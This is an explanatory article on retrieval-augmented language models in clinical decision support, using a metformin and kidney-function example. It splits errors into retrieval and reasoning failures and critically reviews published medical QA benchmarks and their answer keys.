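# Language models in clinical decision support: why correct evidence does not guarantee a correct answer

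## How does a language model turn clinical evidence into an answer?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations at the time of a decision, such as a warning that two drugs interact. *Clinical decision support (CDS)*, a US government reference page from October 2026, also lists reminders and guidelines. Developers now also build it on large language models, which learn patterns from a very large body of text and use them to write new text, a word or part of a word at a time.

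A language model can answer many medical questions from its training alone. But guidelines and drug information change after training ends, and clinicians often want to see the basis for advice before acting on it. Many clinical systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents or records and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Everything in that input, including the question, is the model's context.

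A doctor may ask whether metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, is safe for a 71-year-old woman with diabetes and kidney disease. Poor kidney function raises the risk that metformin will cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Poor kidney function also makes many other drugs riskier. According to *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, adverse reactions often come from overdosing, and impaired kidneys are a frequent cause of overdosing.

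The answer depends on her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, in mL/min/1.73 m². The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016) told prescribers not to use metformin at all below an eGFR of 30, and advised against starting it between 30 and 45. If a patient already takes metformin and her eGFR falls below 45, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. Suppose this patient's latest eGFR is 38. If she is not on metformin, the advice is not to start it. If she already takes it, the doctor has to decide whether she should continue.

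### Medical knowledge and patient data

The system needs two kinds of information to get this right. The cut-offs are medical knowledge, which applies to everyone and is found in guidelines, trials and drug references. The eGFR of 38 is patient data. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on which of these programs count as medical devices, makes much the same distinction. It classes symptoms, certain test results and discharge summaries as patient-specific information, and guidelines, peer-reviewed studies, textbooks and drug labeling as other medical information.

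Patient data includes structured data and clinical notes. Structured data consists of coded fields and tables, such as a laboratory value with its unit and date, a diagnosis code, or a medication order marked active or stopped. Clinical notes are free text written by clinicians, such as progress notes and discharge summaries. Software can easily sort and filter structured data, but a coded field contains only what someone entered. The medication list may show an active order for metformin while a note from the spring records that the patient stopped taking it because it upset her stomach. If the note is right, the doctor is actually asking about restarting the drug.

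### From question to citation

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe the standard design. Before anyone asks a question, the developers choose the documents, split them into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. The system converts the incoming query into a vector **q** in the same way and compares it with each passage vector **p**, usually by cosine similarity:

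cos(**q**, **p**) = **q** · **p** / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖)

The value is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The system adds the *k* passages with the highest values to the model's input, and the model uses that input to write its answer. Errors can occur at each step.

The system first has to turn the doctor's question into a search. A query about "diabetes drugs and kidney disease" is too vague to retrieve the metformin cut-offs reliably, and a search of the record that omits the medication list will miss the fact the answer depends on. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), a team's report on a shared task in answering questions from patient records, gives an example. The model had to rewrite a family's worried message as a short clinical question, but it kept the spelling errors ("not eatin feeling weak and shakey"). The team traced this to its own prompt,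 which had told the model not to rephrase or correct anything.

Retrieval may miss the relevant passage or return an outdated one. Before 2016, metformin's labeling used blood creatinine alone to assess kidney function, which kept the drug from some patients who, FDA concluded from later studies, could take it safely. An old textbook passage with a creatinine cut-off can match a query about metformin and kidney function as well as the new label does, because cosine similarity measures likeness of content and does not account for date.

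*Selection.* Only some of the passages that reach the model are relevant to the question. The rest are distractors, which seem plausible but do not help to answer it. For example, under the metformin label, doctors should stop the drug for certain scans with iodinated contrast if the eGFR is between 30 and 60. This patient's eGFR is in that range, but the rule is irrelevant unless she is having such a scan. In one case from *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, the model did not use the main note on a patient's treatment for deep vein thrombosis and instead wrote about alcohol and the blood thinner Coumadin.

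*Interpretation.* The model must then apply the passage to the patient. It must recognize that 38 falls between 30 and 45, use the latest result rather than last year's, and distinguish the rule for starting metformin from the rule for continuing it. Mistakes here can be subtle. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Many models suggested that the therapist could give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically give no specific feedback at that point, though they may comment on things like how long the patient wrote.

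A model can read the evidence correctly and still give a wrong answer, especially when the answer involves arithmetic. Between July and September 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses in kidney injury (*User Beware*, 2026). For a 10-kilogram child, Claude proposed 320 to 400 mg a day and converted this to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. The correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7 mg per kilogram per hour. The daily dose was also well below what the literature supports, although the equations in the response looked credible.

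*Citation.* Finally, the system attaches sources. A full citation for the metformin answer must include the label, the laboratory result and the medication order. The model in *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* had trouble with claims that several sentences support jointly, and left its citations incomplete. Good sources also do not guarantee good advice. In the tests by Hambrick and colleagues, every source that Perplexity cited was real and fitted the patient's condition, yet its doses scored only 69% for agreement with the literature.

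### Sufficient evidence and two kinds of error

To find out where a system loses accuracy, an evaluator needs to know whether the model had the information it needed to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question Q with a context C as having sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C. The evaluator can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer.

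Under this definition, a context that supports several answers is sufficient only if it also contains enough information to choose between them. In one of the paper's examples, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about his train from Paris to Marseille shows that he lives in France. Similarly, in the metformin case, the label and the eGFR of 38 support two possible answers unless the context also includes the medication history.

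Joren and colleagues let a context count as sufficient even when the answer it supports is wrong, because they wanted a test that works while a system is running and nobody knows the correct answer. The old creatinine passage could pass that test. Clinicians need a stricter definition, in which evidence is sufficient when the context contains everything needed to reach the *correct* answer.

Under the stricter definition, a wrong answer is a retrieval error if the context lacked sufficient evidence and a reasoning error if the evidence was sufficient. Reasoning errors include misreading and misinterpreting the evidence.

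Whether an error counts as retrieval or reasoning depends on what the context contains when the model answers, regardless of which component failed. A wrong answer is a retrieval error if a filter removes the metformin label before the model receives it, and a reasoning error if the model receives the label but relies on the contrast-scan rule instead. This boundary is awkward in systems where the model writes its own searches. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides failures with insufficient evidence into retriever errors, where a good query failed to bring back the evidence, and search errors, where flawed reasoning produced a bad query. Both are retrieval errors by the definition above, but a better search engine may do little to fix search errors, such as when the model searches for the wrong drug.

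Sometimes the evidence does not exist. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested a system on the records of patients with a blood cancer, and its reviewer had a separate category for information absent from the patient's record. The right response in such cases is abstention, which means declining to answer or stating that the evidence is insufficient.

### Splitting the accuracy score

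The two kinds of error lead to a simple formula. Let *s* be the share of questions for which the context holds sufficient evidence, *a* the accuracy on those questions, and *b* the accuracy on the rest. Then:

accuracy = *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*

Suppose that *s* = 0.70, *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.40. Questions with sufficient evidence contribute 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595 to overall accuracy, and the others contribute 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.715, and the error rate is 0.285.

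If retrieval were perfect (*s* = 1), accuracy would rise to *a* = 0.85. This would remove 0.135 of the original shortfall, but further improvements to the search engine could not reduce the remaining 0.150.

These two figures differ from the shares of the two kinds of error. If the system always answers, retrieval errors occur on 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.180 of all questions and reasoning errors on 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105. Perfect retrieval would not eliminate the whole 0.180, because the model would still answer incorrectly on 15% of the questions for which retrieval had failed. Those errors, 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045 of all questions, would then count as reasoning errors. Counting all retrieval errors as avoidable through better search therefore overestimates the benefit.

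All this assumes that *a* stays the same when retrieval improves, but it may not. The questions that the retriever used to miss may be harder. Also, the easiest way to find more evidence is to retrieve more passages, which places the useful ones in a longer context. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three fairly small models on non-clinical questions. In controlled examples, all three answered substantially better from isolated evidence than from the same evidence inside a long context. On questions that required combining several facts, the models did better with the full context than with a short list of retrieved passages, probably because the short list left out some of the necessary facts.

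So a longer context can raise *s* while lowering *a*. If extra passages raise *s* from 0.70 to 0.90 but lower *a* from 0.85 to 0.78, accuracy is 0.742, compared with 0.805 if *a* had stayed the same.

### Why one score is not enough

Three quite different systems can arrive at the same 0.715:

| *s* | *a* | *b* | Accuracy | Accuracy with perfect retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.715 | 0.85 |
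| 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.715 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.715 | 0.95 |

The numbers are invented, but the choice is real. A hospital that spends its budget on better search would gain a great deal with the system in the last row and almost nothing with the one in the middle. It cannot tell from the overall score which system it has. To find out, somebody has to label each context as sufficient or not, and these labels contain errors too. The best automatic rater that Joren and colleagues tried agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples. Kim and colleagues point out that most medical studies skip this work and score only the final result. Later studies that separate the two losses reach different conclusions about which is larger.

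A recent kidney study shows that an overall score can misrepresent a model's skill. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 invented patients, asking which kidney-protecting drugs were missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 82% of the omissions and GPT-5.4 found 91%. Most of the misses came from 20 cases of very advanced kidney disease, in which the question was whether to start a renin–angiotensin inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug. The main international guideline makes no recommendation for these cases, and the researchers did not include their own scoring rule in the prompt. Without these cases, all four models found at least 96.5% of the remaining omissions.

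A correct answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have needed the evidence. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, so a *b* of 0.40 is plausible. Some of those answers came from training. Others were lucky guesses, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases, the passage supplied part of the answer and the model filled in the rest.

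The same thing happens when the evidence is sufficient. A model that learned the metformin cut-offs in training can answer correctly without using the label in its context, and the evaluator will still count that answer toward *a*. As a result, *a* can overstate how well a model uses evidence, which matters most when a guideline changes and what the model learned in training is out of date. Potluri and colleagues make the related point that a model can reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. Testing whether a model uses the evidence requires other methods, such as altering the evidence to see whether the answer changes.

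The annotations by Kim and colleagues suggest that a statement's being correct is only weak evidence that the model cited a relevant passage for it. Medical experts judged 97.1% of statements by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, factually correct when the cited passage was relevant, and 95.2% when it was irrelevant.

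## How often do models answer wrongly when given the right passage?

The most direct way to measure reasoning errors is to skip the search, give the model a gold passage, which experts have marked as supporting the correct answer, and count the wrong answers. If the gold passages contain everything the model needs, then *s* = 1 in the formula above and the error rate is 1 − *a*. Published error rates range from zero to about half. Some of that spread comes from differences between the models, but much of it comes from differences between the tasks and from flaws in the answer keys.

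### When the passage states the answer

Potluri and colleagues designed CARE-RAG for this kind of test. It has 33 questions on Written Exposure Therapy: 18 multiple-choice, 10 yes/no and 5 open-ended. Psychologists who specialize in post-traumatic stress disorder wrote the multiple-choice questions. The yes/no questions came from treatment manuals and guidelines, and cover basic rules such as whether the trauma must be a single event.

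Each model was to answer every question under three conditions, for a total of 99 answers. In the first, it received three gold passages. In the second, the researchers mixed in distractors, which they found by searching with altered questions that kept the original wording but changed its meaning. In the third, they replaced the gold passages with plausible ones that did not contain the answer.

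Thirteen of the 18 models in the results table answered every multiple-choice question correctly. The yes/no scores were lower, even for the leading models of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.7, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.8. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, scored 0.9. For the open-ended questions, the researchers measured how closely the wording resembled a reference text, not whether the answer was right.

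Potluri and colleagues conclude that models still make errors with authoritative passages in the context. That is probably true, but ten questions are too few to establish how often it happens. A score of 0.7 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 93%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo led Gemini 2.5 Pro by only two questions.

More fundamentally, the table does not separate the three conditions, so a model that missed a yes/no question may have had the gold passages or only the misleading ones. The multiple-choice scores are all multiples of 1/18 (0.944 is 17/18 and 0.722 is 13/18), which suggests that they come from a single pass through the questions. If so, the paper does not identify the condition used.

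Some of the yes/no scores are also impossible under the stated design. Several models scored 0.875, which no whole number of correct answers out of 10 or 30 can produce. The commercial models' scores are all multiples of 0.1, while those of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are all multiples of 0.125. The two groups apparently answered different numbers of questions, and the paper doesn't explain why.

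One result looks like a formatting failure. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.222 on multiple choice and zero on yes/no questions, where guessing would get about half right. Yet an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' output) scored its reasoning 0.882 for how well the context supported it, the third-highest score in the table. The scoring program accepted only exact matches with the answer key, so the model may well have given its answers in a different format.

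A psychologist and a psychiatrist reviewed the results and described the missed questions as a grey area in how therapists deliver the treatment. One was the question about giving feedback in the first session. They thought a model could answer it wrongly on a test and still give suitable feedback in therapy.

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, used far more questions. They drew on 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which gather and assess the research on a clinical question, 2,581 recommendations from the American Heart Association, and 289 narrative guidelines from US professional societies and insurers. They first tested the models without any supporting text. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 94.0% of the questions based on the heart recommendations, 60.3% of the Cochrane questions and 56.3% of the narrative guideline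 questions. GPT-5 correctly answered 67.8% of the Cochrane questions.

Results differ between sources partly because the tasks differ. For the heart recommendations, the model read the recommendation itself and judged whether evidence supported it. "Yes" is presumably correct for most advice that a professional society publishes. For the Cochrane questions, the model had to know what the research had found. GPT-5's accuracy on these questions rose from 59.1% for the least-cited reviews to 79.1% for the most-cited, as one would expect of a model working from memory.

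GPT-4o-mini did worst on narrative guideline questions whose correct answer was "no", getting only 31.6% right. In one case it answered that dry needling gives extra benefit to patients with chronic neck pain, although the guideline states that it does not. Wang and Chen attribute the errors to double negatives and other complex wording in the guidelines. But in this part of the study they gave the model only the question, so a gap in its knowledge seems more likely than a misreading.

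They then repeated the Cochrane questions with different abstracts in the context:

| Text supplied with the question | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| The abstract behind the question | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Up to three other abstracts from PubMed | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| A random abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |

With the gold abstract, the error rates were 8.4% and 6.8%. The errors in the PubMed row are harder to classify because the search excluded the original review and the abstracts it returned may not have contained the answer. Random abstracts did little to reduce accuracy.

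The GPT-5 figures with added text are estimates. Wang and Chen reran only 500 questions that GPT-5 had answered wrongly from memory, and with the gold abstract it got 79% of them right. Adding that share of the original errors to the original score gives the published figure:

0.678 + 0.322 × 0.79 = 0.932

This calculation assumes that GPT-5 would keep all its existing correct answers, which the researchers did not test. The PubMed figure follows from the same calculation, with 23% in place of 79%. The random-abstract figure of 65.1% does not match it, because GPT-5 got 10% of the 500 right with a random abstract, which would give 71.0% overall.

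A bigger problem is that the answer key contains errors. GPT-4o generated both the questions and the answers from the abstracts. When the researchers checked 100 of the Cochrane pairs by hand, 86 were fully consistent with the source, 6 were partly correct, and 8 were neither. A model that reads the abstract properly will be marked wrong whenever the key is wrong. Flaws in the key alone could produce an error rate of about 7% or 8%, so the true rate of reasoning errors on these questions may be very low.

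In BioASQ, an annual competition in biomedical question answering, experts prepare the answers and select the passages. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of BioASQ 2026* that in each of the four rounds, at least one system given the expert-selected material answered every yes/no question correctly. The rounds had 65 such questions in total. This is good evidence that yes/no questions are not especially hard for language models, although CARE-RAG might suggest that they are.

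However, these are the best results among the 112 systems entered in this part of the competition, and the smallest round had only 11 yes/no questions. Two of the systems in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) scored 0.935 in the last round, which is the score a single mistake in 16 questions would produce. *Retrieval Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (2026) reports a score of 0.895 in its team's best round, using an open medical model.

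The systems also hardly needed the expert-selected passages for these questions. Without them, the top yes/no scores were still between 0.935 and 1.0. *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025) describes the same pattern a year earlier.

Questions that ask for names were much harder. On scales where 1 is perfect, the top scores were between 0.400 and 0.588 for a single name, such as a gene or disease, and between 0.361 and 0.654 for a list. These scores are preliminary and may rise, because the experts had not yet added synonyms and missing answers to the key. Until they do, a system can lose the point for giving a valid alternative name for a gene.

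### When the model must apply the passage to a patient

Clinicians often need more than a fact that a passage states outright. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, built 639 questions from published reports of unusual patients whose care fell outside standard guidelines. GPT-5.2 wrote each question from a report. Claude 4 Opus then changed details such as the patient's age, replaced medical terms with synonyms and added unrelated illnesses, without changing the correct answer. Physicians rated the questions, and the researchers kept only those that were realistic and had a suitable answer. To answer, a model has to recognize that the report still applies to a somewhat different patient.

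With the original report in the context, five models answered about 10% to 21% of the questions wrongly. GPT-5.2 answered 89.8% correctly, compared with 56.0% from memory. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning scored 86.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 84.4% and MedGemma, Google's open medical model, 78.7%.

The leading general-purpose models made over 40% of their errors by doing a different task from the one in the question, rather than by misreading the report. A model might recommend several treatments together when the question asked for the next step, or add later steps that the report did not call for. The LLM judge marked an answer wrong if it mentioned the right procedure but did not make it the main recommendation. Some doctors would still find such an answer useful, though it could also lead them to do the wrong thing first. MedGemma more often failed to find or use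 what the report said, which accounted for 35.3% of its errors.

GPT-5.2 itself judged the answers, and physicians agreed with it on 93 of 100 sampled answers. That is decent agreement, but 7% disagreement is large compared with an error rate of 10%. The answer key also records what one medical team did for one patient, and in a rare case another choice may be just as reasonable.

Guidelines are also difficult to apply because changing a single fact about the patient can change the right action. If the eGFR of the woman in the metformin example fell from 38 to 28, the advice would change from weighing up whether to continue the drug to stopping it. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 cases, supplying the guideline passage and all the relevant patient facts. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, chose the right action in 58.7% of them. Its accuracy was 66% on the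 original cases, 61% when the researchers edited a fact without changing the correct action, and 49% when the edit changed the correct action. The model got both the original and the edited case right in only 35% of the pairs where the correct action changed. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, generated the answer key, so some of the apparent errors may again be mistakes in the key.

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a small model decide which of nine guideline treatment scenarios applied to a patient with lung cancer. Given the guideline's entry rules word for word, the model chose the same scenario as the patient's clinicians in 59.5% of cases. To separate the model's mistakes from other sources of disagreement, they also used an ordinary computer program to apply the rules to the same patient data. The program matched the clinicians in 79.9%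 of cases.

The program does not misread rules, so most of its 20% shortfall must have other causes. Clinicians may have had good reasons to depart from the guideline, the patient data may have contained mistakes, or the researchers' keyword search may have misidentified the scenario in the clinicians' plan. The 20.4-point gap between the model and the program is a better estimate of the model's errors than its full 40.5% shortfall. The gap was much wider for cancer that had spread to other organs, where the model matched the clinicians in 49.1% of cases and the program did so in 86.8%.

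Lu and colleagues also used a set of 7,458 cases in which the model had to reach a guideline's conclusion with that guideline available. Qwen3-8B reached the correct conclusion in 83.2% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 74.3%. When the models only extracted the patient's details and a program applied the rules, agreement with the guideline rose to 96.3% and 92.2%.

All these guideline results come from models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and they probably overstate the error rate of the leading models of late 2026. *VELD-QA* (2026) provides some evidence on those newer models from outside medicine. It tested question answering over long documents, giving models either the gold pages alone or three retrieved pages. When the three pages included every gold page, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the gold pages alone. Gemini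 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of the Gemini errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

This comparison between gold passages with and without distractors suggests that a few irrelevant pages now do little damage to the strongest models, but it does not measure how often those models misapply a guideline to a patient. CARE-RAG set up the same comparison but did not report it separately.

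### When the model has the case but no reference text

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received the history, examination findings and laboratory results, and answered questions in stages, from the possible diagnoses through testing to the final diagnosis and treatment. The researchers ran every case three times, and medical students scored the answers.

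According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the study, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. The models did much worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, where Rao and colleagues report failure rates "often exceeding 0.80". A synopsis for clinicians, epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026), says the rate was above 80% for all models, a stronger claim than the paper's.

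The scoring explains how that figure can be so high when the models' overall accuracy was 81% to 90%. A model failed a question unless it included every correct option and excluded every incorrect one. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all eight right with a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and so fail 83% of such questions. The accuracy measure appears to have been less strict. In the researchers' regression, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the failure rate implies.

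The same skill can look strong under a different scoring rule. According to epocrates' summary of a 2026 study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 model included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases. The list only had to contain the correct diagnosis, which is arguably the more relevant test for a doctor who wants to avoid overlooking a disease, although a list padded with unlikely conditions can lead to unnecessary investigations.

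Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, but a failed question could equally mean that the model listed one condition too many. The study also did not test clinicians, so it cannot show whether doctors would have done better under the same rule. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) compared models with doctors on a prenatal diagnosis examination. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got perfect scores on the matching questions, which mainly test recall. On questions about individual patients, the best model scored up to 25 percentage points lower than the chief physician.

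The 80% failure rate is not comparable with the error rates for gold passages because Rao and colleagues supplied the patient data but no medical reference text. They also switched off web search and optional reasoning settings. A model could leave a disease off the list because it misread the laboratory results, or because it did not know that the disease can cause them. Only the first is clearly a reasoning error, since in the second case the context lacked medical knowledge that the model needed.

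## Do more errors come from finding evidence or from using it?

In the gold-passage tests, the researchers had already found the evidence. A working system must find its own, and researchers disagree about whether more errors come from the search or from the model's use of the results. Several teams have sorted wrong answers by cause and attributed most of them to retrieval. Lee and colleagues, whose models made many mistakes even when given the right case report, conclude that better retrieval alone is unlikely to eliminate the errors.

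In most published counts, more errors come from retrieving evidence than from using it. But those counts come mainly from older models with fairly simple search, and the rules for classifying errors tend to favor retrieval as the cause.

### Counting wrong answers by cause

Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, asked four models 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on narrowed carotid arteries and one on acute stroke. For each question, the system retrieved five of 770 passages. Two specialists, who did not know which model wrote each answer, rated the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% correctly from memory and 57.6% with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 70.6%.

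One author then reviewed the 50 wrong answers and attributed 40 to retrieval, 8 to reasoning and 2 to the phrasing of the question. In some retrieval failures, the passages were not specific enough to distinguish carotid surgery from stenting. In others, the software had made the guideline's tables unreadable when it extracted the text, which a better search engine would not fix. The reasoning errors included misread age limits for hemicraniectomy, an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve pressure on the brain. Claude made no reasoning errors. Vach and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on retrieval.

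The 40 retrieval errors are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because all four models worked from the same search results. One failed search could produce four wrong answers, so as few as 11 failed searches could account for all 40. The author also did not sort the 78 answers rated "inaccurate" by cause, and that category included logical inconsistencies. None of Claude's errors were attributed to reasoning, but it had only nine wrong answers. If reasoning caused one in five of its errors on average, roughly the rate for the other three models, a set of nine would still contain no reasoning errors about 13% of the time.

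*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) gives a somewhat more even split for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A single rater found that the search missed every relevant page in 35.9% of errors, a filter discarded a relevant page in 19.7%, and a rewritten query drifted off topic in 14.9%. In the other 29.5%, the model misinterpreted a relevant page. If the first three count as retrieval errors, retrieval accounts for about 70% of all errors.

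The result also depends on how raters label answers with two faults. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 511 questions about cancers with a particular kind of genetic instability. When the models used retrieval, retrieval failures often accounted for more than half of the errors. Two experts gave each wrong answer the first label that fit from an ordered list: misread question, retrieval failure, ignored context, reasoning error. An answer with both missing evidence and bad reasoning therefore counted as a retrieval failure. The experts agreed closely (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that they applied the rule consistently.

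Jiao and colleagues also start at the beginning of the process and attribute each failure to the earliest component that made it unrecoverable. This is sensible for deciding what to repair, since there is little point in correcting a model's reasoning about the wrong passage. It is less useful for judging how well the model would have reasoned about the right passage.

Comparing a model's scores with retrieved and gold passages avoids having to decide what caused each error. On Lee and colleagues' rare-case questions, GPT-5.2 scored up to about 82% with retrieved reports and 89.8% with the gold report. Its error rate therefore fell from about 18% to 10%, so more than half of the errors remained. The 8-point improvement may overstate how many errors come from retrieval, because supplying only the gold report also removes the distractors. However, some of the remaining 10% will be disputes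 with the answer key rather than failures to use the evidence.

### Losses at both stages

In a Yale-led evaluation published in November 2025, Kim and colleagues examined each stage separately. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 annotations on answers to 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, answered every question with and without retrieval. The search covered research abstracts, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia, and returned 16 passages per question.

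Only 22% of these passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. The 16 passages together supported only 33% of the statements on the experts' list of "must-haves" for a complete answer. Results were worse for the exam questions, probably because their long case histories gave the search engine too much to match.

The models then chose poorly from the passages they received. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant (precision), and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available (recall). Llama's precision was 43% and its recall 27%. Recall understates how well the models chose, since a model that has three passages supporting the same fact needs to cite only one. The low precision is a clearer sign of poor selection. Citing irrelevant passages also reduced accuracy more for Llama, the smaller model. Its statements were correct 93.8% of the time when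 it cited a relevant passage but only 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one, while the difference for GPT-4o was slight.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell by 1 percentage point. GPT-4o's drop was only 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Two examples make the harm more plausible. Without retrieval, GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal, but with retrieval it used an upper limit of 25 from a passage that did not fit the question and called the level abnormal. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned material about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the plant.

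Kim and colleagues also counted how many must-have statements GPT-4o included, depending on what the search had found:

| Evidence for the statement | Included without retrieval | Included with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% |

The search missed the evidence for two-thirds of the statements, so retrieval was by far the more common failure. Yet GPT-4o included 62.1% of the statements for which it had no evidence, and only 71.7% of those for which it had evidence and cited it. If the 71.7% rate also held for the statements whose evidence was missed, perfect retrieval would add at most about 10 percentage points and leave out at least 28% of the must-have statements. This estimate is rough because the experts counted partial support as support, and a model may omit a fact for brevity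 rather than because it failed to understand it.

The team then tried two remedies. For the first, they trained a small model on the experts' labels to filter out irrelevant passages. Training was necessary because GPT-4o kept only 32% of the relevant passages when simply prompted to do the filtering. For the second, they had the model draft an answer and used the draft as a new search query. This raised the share of passages that the trained filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32% on one set of exam questions.

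Compared with no retrieval, using both remedies raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and by 8.2 points on the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same tests, but did not improve on three others where it already scored well. Llama already scored 62.0% on MedMCQA with ordinary retrieval of 32 passages, and the remedies raised this to 64.8%. The gain over ordinary retrieval was much larger on MedQA, another exam benchmark, where the remedies raised accuracy with 16 passages from 66.0% to 76.2%.

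Filtering helps partly because it removes irrelevant passages that the model would otherwise fail to ignore. Its success therefore does not show that the search engine was the main problem.

### When the collection lacks the answer

Some retrieval failures occur because the answer is not in the collection. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, gave two models, Llama 3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B, excerpts from the main HIV guidelines. The benchmark has 63 questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Retrieval slightly lowered both models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and knowledge. In many cases the model responded that the excerpts did not contain the answer, for example when asked which cells HIV infects, which is basic biology that there is little reason to include in a treatment guideline.

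The researchers then removed the questions for which the models had said this. Retrieval now improved Llama's scores on standard patient questions and complex cases, though it still lowered them on simple factual questions. It raised MedGemma's scores on standard patient questions but lowered them on simple factual questions and complex cases.

Some of the apparent harm therefore came from gaps in the guidelines or in the search. But the models themselves determined which questions to remove, and a model can miss a relevant passage or fail to detect that one is absent. MedGemma's improvement was also measured on a category that had only ten questions before any were removed. It would have been better for a clinician to check whether each set of excerpts contained the answer.

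Zhang and colleagues kept the model and questions the same but changed the collection of documents the model drew on. On questions drawn from research published after GPT-4o's training ended, the model scored 76.3% from memory, 55.3% with general cancer guidelines, and 97.4% with a specialist research database. The percentages suggest there were only 38 such questions, but the 42-point difference between the two collections is too large to be due to chance. The researchers wrote the questions from the specialist database, so the collection matched the questions more closely than a hospital could expect.

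### Missing patient data

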